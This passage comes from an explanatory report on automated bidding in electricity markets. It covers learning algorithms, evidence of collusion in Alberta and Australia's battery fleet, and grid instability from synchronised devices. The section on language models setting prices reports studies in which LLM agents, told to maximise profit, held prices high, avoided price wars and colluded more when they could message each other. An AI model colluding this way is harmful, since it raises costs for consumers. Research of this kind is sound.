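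Demand, costs and transmission limits also stayed the same throughout each simulation, so an unexpected price drop could come only from a change in someone's bid. This made undercutting easier to notice than in a real market, where a windy afternoon or a repaired transmission line might also lower the price.

The 100,000 rounds of training would take almost a year in a market that clears every five minutes. The programs bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds, or about two weeks. An owner is unlikely to accept random bids for a real power plant but could train the software in a simulation first. The software would then have to adapt to rivals and conditions that the simulation left out.

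### A larger market with independent learners

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 66 generators on a 29-bus model of the British grid. Each generator's program bid to maximise that generator's own profit and had no access to rivals' private information, even during training.

In the day-ahead market, the programs learned to bid about 1.5 times their generators' costs. When Pan and colleagues raised one generator's bid further and left the others unchanged, profit did not improve. If all 66 generators had bid twice their costs, their combined profit would have been much higher. The programs had found a profitable individual markup but not the larger profit available if they all bid higher. On two other networks, including a 151-unit model of the NEM, the programs bid only 1.07 to 1.29 times cost.

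The difference was clearer in the market for reserves. If all 66 generators had raised their reserve bids to £150 per MWh, together they would have earned an extra £9.05 million a day. One generator acting alone could gain at most £0.08 million. The programs earned £0.56 million to £3.69 million a day more than truthful bidders would have, so they missed most of the joint gain. In the real-time market, a generator that raised its bid usually lost sales to competitors. Bids there fell during training to between 1.04 and 1.40 times cost, depending on the learning method.

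These results are evidence that learning bidders do not always collude, but the design left little opportunity to punish undercutting. In the day-ahead market, each program received its own plant's condition and a demand forecast, but not past prices or rivals' bids, so it could hardly detect that a rival had undercut it. Coordination should also be harder among 66 generators than among four, so the two power-market experiments do not necessarily conflict.

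Pan and colleagues did find another form of manipulation. In a local market, a network operator paid battery operators to relieve an overloaded line. When 24 battery operators used the same learned policy, their planned charging put more load on the line, and the share of periods in which the network operator bought relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. Excluding this extra charging from the baseline largely removed the effect. The manipulation resembles the inflated baselines described earlier, except that here the software learned it through trial and error.

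### Some algorithms compete more than others

The choice of algorithm can change the result even when the market stays the same. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared three learning methods in price competition between two sellers. Tabular Q-learning, which Calvano and colleagues also used, stores its estimates in a table. DQN and PPO use neural networks. DQN estimates the value of each price, while PPO adjusts the probability of choosing each one.

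| Learning method | Training steps | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 1,000,000 | 0.6 |
| DQN | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| PPO | 100,000 | 0 |

These figures come from a market similar to Calvano and colleagues', with each method competing against a copy of itself. The neural-network methods were more competitive than Q-learning, although they had a tenth of the training. They also quickly outperformed Q-learning programs that had already finished training. Competition between DQN and PPO tended to reduce the risk of high prices further.

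In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada and colleagues also find that several alternatives to Q-learning did not cooperate. One of them, an actor-critic method, consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so an owner has a reason to replace a simple program that keeps prices high by mistake. Abada and colleagues suggest that if competing owners all choose overly simple algorithms anyway, that choice might be a sign of tacit collusion.

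Neural networks do not guarantee competition, since Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also used them and their programs learned to punish deviations. Deng and colleagues' comparison shows that results for tabular Q-learning may not apply to more advanced software, which could be more or less likely to collude. The comparison did not include electricity, so it cannot show which method would be safest in a power market.

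### Learners that cannot sustain collusion

Nisan and Zerah prove that a broad class of algorithms, which they call domination-avoiding, cannot sustain high prices in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues studied. A price is δ-dominated if some other price would have earned more in all but a fraction δ of past rounds, which means at least 99% of them when δ = 0.01.

A domination-avoiding algorithm learns to almost never choose dominated prices. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be some δ > 0 such that, over a long enough run, the algorithm picks δ-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of rounds on average. This must hold however the rivals behave.

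The proof eliminates prices in stages. Suppose two sellers have no production costs and can charge $2, $3, $4 or $5. They share 100 customers, most of whom choose the cheaper seller. Nisan and Zerah's demand formula gives the following profits for one seller.

| Own price | Rival charges $5 | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $3 | Rival charges $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $250 | $134 | $60 | $24 |
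| $4 | $292 | $200 | $108 | $48 |
| $3 | $264 | $219 | $150 | $81 |
| $2 | $191 | $176 | $146 | $100 |

Charging $4 always earns more than charging $5, so both sellers eventually stop charging $5. Charging $4 could make sense while a rival still charged $5, but once neither seller charges $5, $3 always earns more than $4, so they stop charging $4 too. The elimination ends there because neither $3 nor $2, the competitive price, is always better than the other. Nisan and Zerah prove that prices in their two-seller market end up within two price steps of the competitive level.

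The class includes all mean-based algorithms, multiplicative weights with a learning rate that declines over time, and algorithms that minimise internal regret. An algorithm of this last kind checks whether it would have done better by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. Low regret in the ordinary sense is not enough, since Nisan and Zerah show that it can coexist with arbitrarily high prices in this market.

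Q-learning does not belong to the class because it takes future profits into account. In the example, a Q-learner may keep charging $5 if it has learned that cutting to $4 starts a price war. Using memory does not by itself exclude an algorithm, since a domination-avoiding algorithm still qualifies if it runs a separate copy of itself for each of a limited number of past situations.

This is a problem for batteries, which have to plan ahead. A battery loses money when it charges at a positive price and makes its profit later, so an algorithm that scored every interval by its immediate profit would never charge. The designer could instead apply the algorithm to whole-day plans or count the expected value of stored energy as income, but Nisan and Zerah's pricing result would not automatically apply to the resulting market.

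The pricing result also assumes two identical sellers that both use domination-avoiding algorithms. A more general theorem covers any game with a limited number of players and choices, but it rules out only the strategies that this staged elimination removes. In the uniform-price auction with generators A, B and C, B's bid of just under $80 is its best response when A bids its true cost, so elimination never removes that bid. Even a program that could not collude might therefore learn to use market power.

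### When language models set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed language models in a pricing experiment like that of Calvano and colleagues. They instructed each model to maximise long-term profit. They gave it past prices and its own sales, but did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was also software. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

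Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but profits under the first were close to a monopolist's. An owner could therefore raise prices by rewording an instruction, without intending to encourage collusion.

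Fish and colleagues also investigated why the models avoided price cuts. They rewound a simulation, replaced a model's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The model then charged substantially more, which is evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. The models also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices themselves for several periods. Prices were also high with GPT-5.2, a more recent model, and language models coordinated in first-price auctions as well.

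The evidence from electricity is less clear. In the household trading experiment by Lotfi and colleagues, the price climbed well above equilibrium when language models traded, but it also settled above equilibrium under a simple trial-and-error algorithm with no strategy for punishing rivals. The experiment did not test whether sellers would punish a rival for charging less, so the rise among language models could reflect weak bargaining by buyers instead of collusion between sellers.

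Lotfi and colleagues also tested what happened when the utility raised both its buying and selling prices by 7 cents. The trial-and-error algorithm kept using bids that had worked before and did worse than random bidding. The language models adjusted immediately, so a regulator could not rely on a change in market conditions to disrupt their strategies for long.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) looks more closely at communication between sellers. Five language models acted as buyers and five as sellers over 30 rounds. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Pressure to increase profits made collusion start sooner and go further, while regulatory oversight reduced it. Using different models did not always protect against collusion. This suggests that the benefit Deng and colleagues found from mixing learning algorithms may not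 extend to language models.

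## Shared bidding software and public data in real markets

A researcher can change one program's bids in a simulation and watch how its rivals respond, but investigators of a real market have to work from past bids and prices. The data from Alberta, in western Canada, were unusually good because the system operator published every recent bid, leaving out only the bidders' names.

### Recognising rivals in Alberta

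Alberta runs an hourly uniform-price auction. In 2013, five large firms controlled about 64% of capacity. A firm could split each plant's output into up to seven blocks, priced from C$0 to C$999.99 per MWh, and could change the prices until two hours before the hour began. About ten minutes after each hour ended, the operator published the Historical Trading Report, which listed the price and quantity of every block offered in that hour.

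In August 2013, Alberta's market monitor alleged that large firms were using the report to raise prices. It described ten days between August 2011 and April 2013 on which it believed firms had "tagged" their bids with recognisable patterns. A firm could tag a high-priced block to show rivals that it meant to keep the price there for the next few hours. The rivals could then raise their own prices without worrying that the firm would undercut them.

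The monitor did not disclose the patterns, but *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) found that certain firms' bids were often easy to identify. *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2019) describes two firms' patterns. On the first day of a month, TransCanada's prices ended in 6 cents plus a multiple of 9 cents, such as .06, .15 or .24. The starting point rose by one cent each day through the seventh, then returned to 6 cents on the eighth. TransCanada used this pattern in almost every hour from May 2010 until August 2013, when the monitor made its allegations public.

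Capital Power used its pattern only on certain days and only for high-priced blocks, which it set exactly one dollar apart. On those days it priced several generating units very high and kept them there. TransCanada then raised its bids on several of its own units but kept them below Capital Power's.

Such patterns can have innocent explanations. People in the industry told Brown and Eckert that a firm might use a pattern to spot its own bids in the public data, or that a bored employee might have invented it. Brown and Eckert therefore calculated whether each firm could have raised its expected profit by changing its bids while its rivals kept theirs. A firm that was only using its own market power should have had little to gain. Both TransCanada and Capital Power could have earned more. On days with the one-dollar pattern, Capital Power could have raised its hourly expected profit by up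 to 18.5% by lowering some prices. Start-up costs did not explain why it had not done so. ATCO, a large firm with no visible pattern, bid much as a firm maximising its own profit would.

These results support the monitor's suspicion, although they cover only profits from the hourly auction. A firm might accept lower profits there if high prices helped it sell contracts on better terms.

In May 2017, the Alberta Utilities Commission ordered the operator to stop publishing the report. A majority of the commission found that the report had strengthened market power under certain conditions and that firms could use it to send signals, but did not find that it had led to coordination in any specific instance. Brown and colleagues point out that the hearing focused on what each firm could do alone and that the economic evidence did not examine the pricing patterns.

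### Who writes the bids for Australia's batteries

Each of Alberta's firms wrote its own bids, so they would have needed codes to coordinate. Many battery owners in the NEM, however, get their bids from a provider that also serves their competitors. Eschenbaum, an economist at the consultancy Swiss Economics, examined the effect of sharing a provider in a July 2026 study, revised in August.

No public register lists which software each battery uses, but Eschenbaum identified the provider for 42 of 52 batteries from company filings, owners' statements and known combinations of hardware and software. Together these 42 can discharge 6.64 gigawatts (GW). Tesla's Autobidder runs 14 of them, with 2.32 GW, and Fluence's Mosaic runs ten, with 2.19 GW, so the two systems control about two-thirds of the capacity whose provider is known. Fluence's share of that capacity is 63% in New South Wales, while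 Tesla's is 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria.

The data run from April 2025 to February 2026, and the information available to bidders changed during that period. Before July 2025, bidders had to infer from prices and output how much energy their rivals' batteries held. Since 1 July 2025, AEMO has published each region's total state of charge for the latest five-minute interval and each battery's state of charge for the previous trading day. If a region's batteries are nearly empty at 6 p.m., every bidder can now see that power may soon be scarce.

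### Bids that move together

Eschenbaum measured how closely the bids of pairs of batteries moved together within each day. A correlation of 1 would mean that two batteries' bids rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

| Pair of batteries | Timing of rebids, before reform | Timing, after | Price level of bids, before reform | Price level, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
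| Same provider, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.371 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.178 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.271 | 0.226 |

Batteries that share a provider tend to rebid at the same moments even when they are in different regions, probably because they use common forecasts or update schedules. Within the same region, their timing became much more similar after the reform.

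The evidence on price levels is weaker. Eschenbaum reports that the reform strengthened co-movement, but the correlation between batteries with the same provider and region barely changed. The gap between these pairs and the others widened because the others became less correlated. The effect was larger for the highest price bands, which matter most for withholding.

The reform also seems to have made batteries bid better. They raised their high-priced bids when regional storage was low and reduced them when it was plentiful. Eschenbaum could find a change to the energy bid that would have earned the battery at least $1 more in 21.7% of sampled intervals before the reform and 8.8% afterwards.

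Bids that move together are not enough to show that batteries are coordinating. When a forecast provider raises its forecast of the evening price, stored energy becomes more valuable to all the batteries that use the forecast, so their honest bids rise together.

Shared forecasts can still cost consumers money. Suppose buyers use 100 MWh in a quiet hour and 200 MWh in an hour when supply is tight. When batteries rely on many different forecasts, the prices are $80 and $120 per MWh. When they all rely on the same one, they react more sharply as a group, and the prices are $50 and $150. The average of the two prices is $100 either way, but buyers pay $35,000 instead of $32,000 because the price rises in the hour when they use more power. Eschenbaum shows with a simple model that concentration among providers can have this effect even if each battery bids only for its owner's profit.

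### Whose profit explains a refusal to sell

To look for something beyond shared forecasts, Eschenbaum tested whether batteries turned down sales that would have been profitable for their owners:

1. Estimate what each battery's stored energy could earn later in the day, using the previous 90 days of market data.
2. Choose a battery that had capacity priced just above the clearing price between 4 and 10 p.m. Lower the price of some of that capacity so that the battery would sell more, and leave every other bid unchanged.
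3. Clear the market again with an open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch program. In a check against real prices, the copy was typically within 5 cents per MWh.
4. Calculate the change in profit for the battery's owner, G, and for other firms' batteries that use the same provider, L. Both include changes in the value of stored energy.

If the software bids only for the owner, G should not be positive on average, because a positive G means that the battery passed up a profitable sale. L is usually negative, because the extra sale lowers the price for everyone. A program that gives weight λ to the other firms' profits will refuse the sale if

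G + λL ≤ 0

Suppose the sale would earn the owner $40 and cost the provider's other customers $60. A program with λ = 0 should sell, while one with λ = 1 would not, because the combined result is a $20 loss. Any λ of at least two-thirds would explain a decision not to sell.

Eschenbaum chose the λ that left the least unexplained profit across all the altered bids:

Q(λ) = Σ w · max{G + λL, 0}²

The weights w balance the sample, and squaring makes large missed profits count more. The test used 49,481 altered bids from 12 batteries on Tesla's software and seven on Fluence's. Other providers had too few separately owned batteries in the same region.

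The result depended on the provider's share of near-margin battery capacity, which is capacity priced within one band of the clearing price. When the share was between roughly 30% and 70%, the best-fitting λ was at least 0.75 for both providers and usually 1, meaning the batteries bid as if other customers' profits mattered nearly as much as their owners'. Below 30%, including other customers' profits barely improved the fit, although Eschenbaum judges the sample large enough to detect an effect. Above 70%, too few intervals involved several owners for a reliable estimate.

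On average, 2.2 separate firms owned the provider's near-margin capacity in the intervals that produced this result. A regulator looking only at ownership would see these firms as competitors. Queensland and Victoria supplied 73% of those intervals, and batteries there were more than twice as concentrated by provider as by owner.

### Checking other explanations

An estimate of λ = 1 is weak evidence by itself. L is usually negative, so giving it more weight almost always makes more refusals look sensible. The loss to any group of batteries selling at the time might therefore seem to explain the bids.

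Eschenbaum checked this with placebo coalitions. Each replaced the provider's other customers with the same number of near-margin batteries of matching capacity from different owners and providers. None of the 500 placebo coalitions explained the refusals as well as the real one, for either provider. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the shared software matters. In another check, the method correctly found that owners give full weight to the profits of their own other batteries.

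The pattern was strongest in rebids from the last 15 minutes before dispatch, when price forecasts are most accurate, and disappeared in bids from more than an hour before. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that a refusal looks irrational only in hindsight because the bidder did not know the final price when it bid.

Mistakes in the estimated value of stored energy are harder to rule out. Eschenbaum calculated the unmeasured cost per MWh that would explain the refusals as well as shared profits do, and compared it with $11, the most the estimated value moved when technical settings changed. In two of Tesla's four ranges of market share, no cost could do this, and in the other two it would have to be $16 and $59. For Fluence, the four costs were $8, $11, $15 and $28, so Eschenbaum's conclusion that the required cost exceeds the $11 benchmark in every range is too strong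 for Fluence.

The $11 benchmark also does not show how far a provider's forecast might differ from Eschenbaum's. If Mosaic forecast a price later in the evening that was $30 higher than Eschenbaum's model did, each battery would hold back energy for its own owner's benefit. Bidding just before dispatch would not remove this uncertainty, since the value of stored energy depends on prices hours later. The placebo test might not rule out a forecasting difference either, because batteries on other software use other forecasts. However, a forecasting difference would not obviously produce the threshold at 30%, so it is a less complete explanation than shared profits.

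Even where the test is most informative, shared profits account for less than about a third of the apparently missed profit. Most of it must have other causes, including errors in the model.

The study estimates that the conduct costs consumers $5.5 million a year, attributing $3.1 million to Tesla's software and $2.4 million to Fluence's. To get this figure, Eschenbaum found the altered bid that would have been best for each owner, multiplied the resulting fall in price by regional demand, and scaled the total up to a year. The average fall in price was $2.70 per MWh.

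Eschenbaum considers the estimate conservative because it changes one battery's bid at a time and covers only the ranges where the test found an effect. A fleet that stopped holding back energy would probably lower prices further. But a battery that sold more at six o'clock would have less to sell at eight, and the estimate does not subtract any increase in later prices.

The threshold may not apply elsewhere. It is a share of battery capacity, so a provider with 30% could have a much smaller share once gas and hydro plants are included. The study also leaves out six days of sustained extreme prices, and its data do not show whether an owner changed provider during the period.

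### How software can count rivals' profits without learning to collude

The Q-learners in earlier simulations had to learn that undercutting led to punishment. A provider that bids for several competitors could produce high prices without this learning, through its choice of settings.

Suppose two owners each have a battery that can sell 50 MWh in an evening hour, and both use the same provider. The provider can choose a setting that sells all 50 MWh or a cautious one that sells 40 MWh. Ignoring the value of unsold energy, each owner's revenue would be as follows.

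| Owner's setting | Other owner sells 50 MWh | Other owner sells 40 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 50 MWh | $5,000 | $5,750 |
| Sell 40 MWh | $4,600 | $5,200 |

An owner choosing alone would sell 50 MWh whatever the other owner did. But if the provider tries each setting on both batteries, it will find that each customer earns $5,000 from selling everything and $5,200 from the cautious setting. An engineer who picks the setting with the better average result will choose the cautious one, perhaps without considering why it raises revenue. Neither owner has to observe the other, remember its bids or threaten it.

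This could also explain a threshold. If the provider ran only a small part of the flexible capacity, the price would hardly change even if all its customers sold cautiously, so selling everything would earn more in the trial. Selling everything would also earn more in a test on past prices, unless the test modelled how the batteries' own sales changed those prices.

A provider might also plan all its customers' batteries in one calculation to maximise their total profit. Eschenbaum's evidence comes from bids, not from the providers' code, so it cannot show whether Tesla or Fluence does either of these things. It also does not show that anyone at either company intended to raise prices.

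### Why Australia's rule-maker was already worried

In 2024 research on algorithmic collusion, published in September 2025, AEMC staff argue that several changes in the NEM have made collusion easier. In 2021, the market moved from settling payments every 30 minutes to every five, which raised the number of rounds from 48 to 288 a day. More rounds give bidders more chances to test rivals' strategies and respond quickly when one of them cuts its price.

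Besides the published bids, bidders can see detailed data on network limits, which AEMO releases with its forecasts. Commercial software can use these data to estimate how much each rival will generate for the rest of the day. For a fee, a participant can also run an offline version of AEMO's dispatch program to test how a different bid would change the result. The staff paper warns against releasing information that would reveal how much energy a competitor can store, but AEMO had already begun releasing battery levels by the time the AEMC published this advice.

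The paper illustrates the danger with a case in which all generators withhold 10% of the capacity in their seven cheapest price bands. Together, these small reductions force the operator to accept a bid from a higher band. Withholding could be tempting because it can raise the price sharply. In a simple example, ten generators each have 100 MW priced at $80 or less, more expensive capacity starts at $300, and demand is 950 MW. If they offer all of this cheaper capacity, the price is $80. If each withholds 10 MW, only 900 MW of it remains, and the price rises to $300.

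A generator that withholds 10 MW in this example risks little, because if one rival offers its full 100 MW, cheap supply is still only 910 MW and the price stays at $300. But each generator would earn more by selling its full capacity while the others withheld, and once five of them did that, the price would return to $80. The AEMC's illustration therefore shows what generators could gain by withholding together, but not how software would learn to keep doing it.

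The staff cite a study of German petrol stations as evidence from a real market. Average margins rose by 9% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% in areas with only two stations. Petrol stations do not have to plan around stored energy or a shared transmission network, so the effect may not be the same size in electricity markets.

The staff also see forward contracts as a protection, because they reduce what a generator gains from a higher spot price. This protection could weaken if prices stayed high, since new contracts would cost more and buyers might sign fewer.

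### Replies from the industry

Fluence and Tesla, which sell bidding software, responded in January 2026 to a government proposal for stricter rules on market misconduct. They wrote before Eschenbaum's study appeared.

Fluence says that collusion of the kind the AEMC describes is not happening in the NEM. It says that traders set the strategy that Mosaic carries out, and that a battery that bids too high risks missing a sale. As evidence of human control, Fluence points to several days of very high prices in June 2025, when many batteries rebid less often than usual and used restricted sets of prices. Four of the six days that Eschenbaum excluded were in that month. Traders may well take over from the software during a crisis but not on an ordinary evening.

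Tesla (2026) similarly argues that Autobidder cannot coordinate with others without explicit human input. Tesla also accepts a "trust but verify" approach and says that independent checks on whether the bidding algorithm treats different owners' batteries independently could increase confidence.

Human control over settings addresses the fear that software will invent its own strategy well, but it addresses Eschenbaum's concern less well. An owner can choose how much risk to take without knowing how the provider's forecast or optimiser treats the provider's other customers, and no owner would have a reason to complain about a setting that raises everyone's revenue.

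Both companies also stress that battery ownership is becoming more diverse. Fluence expects newcomers to control around 40% of the 10.5 GW of battery capacity that had secured funding by April 2025. According to Tesla, established companies that combine generation and retailing won only two of 16 projects in a recent government tender. More owners should mean more competition if each bids separately, but if most of the newcomers buy Autobidder or Mosaic, control of the bids could remain as concentrated as before.

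Declan Kelly, who manages regulatory policy at the energy company Flow Power, defends bidding software more broadly in WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*. Kelly argues that without it, a small battery owner would need an expensive team of traders, so the software helps newcomers compete with the large generators. This is consistent with the evidence on small firms in Texas. Kelly thinks regulators give this benefit too little weight.

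Kelly also doubts that batteries would collude. Their owners have different aims, since some batteries support a retailer's portfolio and others have long-term contracts or provide network services. The market is also complex and has many participants. By colluding, providers would break the law for what Kelly considers marginal gains to their customers. And if most batteries followed the same strategy, a battery that deviated could profit.

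Eschenbaum's test measures that last incentive. Some batteries apparently could have earned more by selling but did not. A profitable opportunity helps competition only if someone notices it and can act on it, and an owner who relies on a provider may never see the alternative bid. Kelly's point about different aims is stronger. A contract might make it sensible not to sell for reasons that public data do not reveal, although such contracts would have to be linked to the choice of provider to explain the placebo result.

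### A growing fleet and falling price spreads

The AER report of August 2026 finds that new batteries helped considerably to lower prices. Evening prices fell in 2025, partly because new batteries offered more power at moderate prices. New capacity also made ownership less concentrated at peak times, and the cost of frequency reserves fell to its lowest level since 2016. If shared software were keeping prices high on a large scale, new batteries should have done little to lower them.

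The AER also notes a recent fall in price spreads, the differences between low and high prices that batteries earn money from. Competition among a growing number of batteries should narrow spreads, whereas battery owners in a successful cartel would hold back enough energy to keep them wide.

Falling spreads do not rule out the smaller effect that Eschenbaum describes. New batteries could lower the evening price by $30 while shared software kept it $2.70 higher than it would otherwise have been. The estimated cost of $5.5 million is also less than 1% of what the batteries on the two systems would earn in a year. At the 2024 average of $150,000 per MW that Kelly reports, those 4.5 GW would bring in about $680 million. Much of the $5.5 million would go to other sellers, because all sellers receive the same clearing price.

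The AER finds no sign of sustained market power across the NEM and considers most bidding consistent with market conditions. Where it does describe bidding that drove up prices, the cause was often a more familiar one, such as coal plant owners rebidding for commercial reasons. Between May and August 2024, this rebidding raised prices and contributed to a week of emergency price limits in New South Wales.

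These findings are easier to reconcile with Eschenbaum's than they first appear, because the AER judges the whole market and measures concentration by ownership. Eschenbaum's effect occurs in some evening intervals and is visible only when batteries are grouped by provider. The AER warns that automated bidding brings risks of manipulation and collusion, and it plans to look more closely at how companies bid their portfolios. To check Eschenbaum's result, it would also need to know which provider bids for each battery, and whether that provider's software uses one customer's data or profits when it bids for another.

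## How automated responses can unbalance a grid

Automated responses can upset the balance between supply and demand even if no bidder colludes or has market power. A million home batteries reacting to the same price at the same moment can affect both the price of power and the frequency of the grid, though each battery is far too small to affect either alone. Inflated bids cost buyers money but don't by themselves upset the balance between supply and demand.

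### A loop between price and demand

Suppose a system operator announces a price every five minutes, and household devices such as car chargers use less power when it rises. The devices do not submit bids, so the operator does not know how they will respond. It assumes demand in the next interval will match the last, and schedules generation and sets the price accordingly.

Each extra megawatt of demand raises the price by $0.10, and the normal price is $50. A brief disturbance pushes the price to $60. If the devices cut 5 MW for every dollar above normal, demand falls by 50 MW, so the operator sets the next price $5 below normal. At $45 the devices use 25 MW more than normal, which raises the following price to $52.50. Each swing is half the size of the one before.

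If the devices cut 15 MW for every dollar, demand falls by 150 MW and the next price is $35. The devices then use 225 MW more than normal, and the price jumps to $72.50. Each swing is 50% larger than the one before.

| Interval | Price if devices cut 5 MW per dollar | Price if devices cut 15 MW per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 2 | $45.00 | $35.00 |
| 3 | $52.50 | $72.50 |
| 4 | $48.75 | $16.25 |
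| 5 | $50.63 | $100.63 |
| 6 | $49.69 | −$25.94 |

The danger to the grid is the gap between scheduled generation and actual demand. In the second interval of the unstable case, the operator has scheduled generation for demand 150 MW below normal, but the devices use 225 MW more than normal. Reserves have to supply the missing 375 MW. By the fourth interval, the gap is 844 MW.

If m is the rise in price for each extra megawatt and k is the devices' response in megawatts per dollar, the price follows

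p(t + 1) − p* = −mk [p(t) − p*]

where p* is the normal price. The swings shrink if mk is less than 1 and grow if it is more. Generators in this example supply 10 MW more for each extra dollar, so the loop is stable as long as the devices respond by less than that.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, extend this condition to supply and demand curves that are not straight lines. They prove that the price settles if, at every price, a 1% change in price alters demand by a smaller percentage than supply. The price can also settle when this condition fails, as in one of their examples, where the percentage change in demand reaches twice that in supply.

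A stable market can still magnify disturbances. If the ratio never exceeds θ, a disturbance to demand can have up to 1 / (1 − θ) times as large an effect on supply. That is a factor of 2 when θ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9.

Roozbehani and colleagues model a market in which every buyer and seller takes the price as given, so no one bids strategically. They also leave out limits on transmission and generator capacity. In one simulated day with five-minute prices, real-time pricing made the market 51 times as volatile. In another, where most demand did not respond to price, volatility rose by a factor of 2.3. They conclude that putting a small share of customers on real-time prices would not seriously destabilise a grid.

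When the simulated operator based its forecast on several past intervals, it could calm small disturbances, but it could calm large ones only if the market was barely unstable to begin with. Customers' habits may help more than a better forecast. In *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016) find that markets can be stable over a wider range when customers consider their past consumption as well as past prices, provided that departing from normal use is burdensome enough for them.

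### When the price anticipates the response

Price feedback can also spread demand out. A retailer whose customers own batteries has a reason to predict when those batteries will charge, because it must pay for any power it failed to buy in advance. If retailers predict correctly, the day-ahead price already reflects the batteries' demand, so an hour that would attract too many of them is no longer cheap.

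Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, simulates 100 German households, half of which own a battery. When prices did not respond to what the batteries did, load in the busiest 1% of hours was 83% higher than without batteries, but it was 6% lower when prices did respond. Price feedback also reduced the number of hours a year in which every battery charged or discharged at full power from 169 to 7.

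Hirth also reviewed 18 earlier simulations of home batteries. Almost all of them found new peaks in demand, and none allowed wholesale prices to respond. Published warnings about home batteries therefore probably overstate the risk.

Hirth's simulation goes straight to prices at which supply and demand agree, while Roozbehani and colleagues ask whether a market would ever reach such prices, so Hirth's result is compatible with the unstable loop. Hirth acknowledges that reaching these prices is difficult when the batteries are identical. If several hours have the same price, charging in any of them costs the same, but if one becomes slightly cheaper, all the batteries switch to it. Once retailers anticipate the switch, that hour becomes the most expensive and the batteries leave it. Batteries with different wear costs are less likely to move together, because they switch at different prices.

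Wholesale prices also cannot protect a neighbourhood with an unusual number of batteries. In Germany, which has one wholesale price for the whole country, such a neighbourhood can overload its transformer without noticeably changing the price. Electric cars are harder to accommodate because they have larger batteries and faster chargers. When half of Hirth's households had a car that charged according to price, the local peak rose by 324% with fixed prices and by 24% with responsive ones. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) likewise argues that wholesale price feedback limits the peaks that cars cause.

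A British field experiment by Lopez Garcia and colleagues, included in Hirth's review, covered 708 battery installations in low-income households, whose tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. After the batteries were installed, the homes' grid imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above their previous evening peak. The tariff's hours and prices were fixed in advance, so the surge in charging could not raise the 2 a.m. price that night.

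### Steps at the start of each hour

Devices and power plants can also synchronise by the clock. Demand changes smoothly, but companies trade electricity in blocks of time, and many plants change their output when a new block begins.

Suppose demand rises steadily from 60 to 64 gigawatts (GW) over an hour, and generators have sold a constant 62 GW for that hour. Supply is 2 GW too high at the start and 2 GW too low at the end. If demand keeps rising at the same rate, output has to jump by 4 GW when the next hour begins. If generators sell power in 15-minute blocks instead, the mismatch is never more than 0.5 GW and each jump is 1 GW.

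Europe's day-ahead market switched from hourly to 15-minute blocks on 1 October 2025. Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations in the European Power Grid*, compared the grid's frequency in the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024.

| October to December | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at least 0.075 hertz above normal | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
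| Time at least 0.075 hertz below normal | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |
| Number of hours with a deviation over 0.1 hertz | 62 | 39 |

The threshold of 0.075 hertz is the largest deviation of this kind that ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, considers acceptable. Böttcher and colleagues doubt that a longer trend explains the improvement, since large deviations were fairly common in the three months before the reform. But frequency varies a good deal from year to year, and three months is a short period to judge from.

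The change did not remove the pattern entirely. Fluctuations every 15 minutes grew as the hourly ones shrank, and many traders still place orders that start and end on the hour. A drop at 10 p.m. also remained. Böttcher and colleagues suggest it comes from wind turbines slowing to comply with night-time noise limits.

These deviations are usually harmless by themselves, but they leave the grid less able to absorb other faults. In January 2019, one coincided with a frozen measurement on four power lines between Germany and Austria, and frequency across continental Europe fell to 49.8 hertz. ENTSO-E (2019) says that supply was never in danger, partly because industrial customers in France had agreed to interruptions. Böttcher and colleagues estimate that the system shed about 1.5 GW of load. Continental Europe met its frequency quality target in 2024 and 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *ALFC report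 2025*.

Battery software has also affected grid frequency. In *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025) found a frequency pattern that repeats exactly once a minute in grids on several continents. On a research campus in Germany, they found the same pattern at transformers serving backup batteries and traced it in one system to a self-test the battery runs every minute. In two other buildings, demand peaked just after the start of each minute and the timing did not drift, as expected if the batteries followed an accurate clock.

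Hartmann and colleagues do not rule out other contributors, and the self-tests are unrelated to prices. Still, they are a measured case of many small devices disturbing a grid because their software follows the same clock. In the Nordic grid, the pattern often exceeds 0.01 hertz and regularly triggers reserves. In Britain, the underlying swing in power has not grown significantly, but its effect on frequency has grown because fewer heavy spinning generators are running to resist changes.

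Hartmann and colleagues suggest giving each battery a random starting time. The same idea would help with cars. If 300,000 cars with 11 kW chargers all started charging in the first second of a cheap hour, demand would jump by 3.3 GW. Spreading their starts at random over 30 minutes would make demand rise by about 110 MW a minute instead, and most drivers wouldn't notice the delay.

### Germany in June 2019

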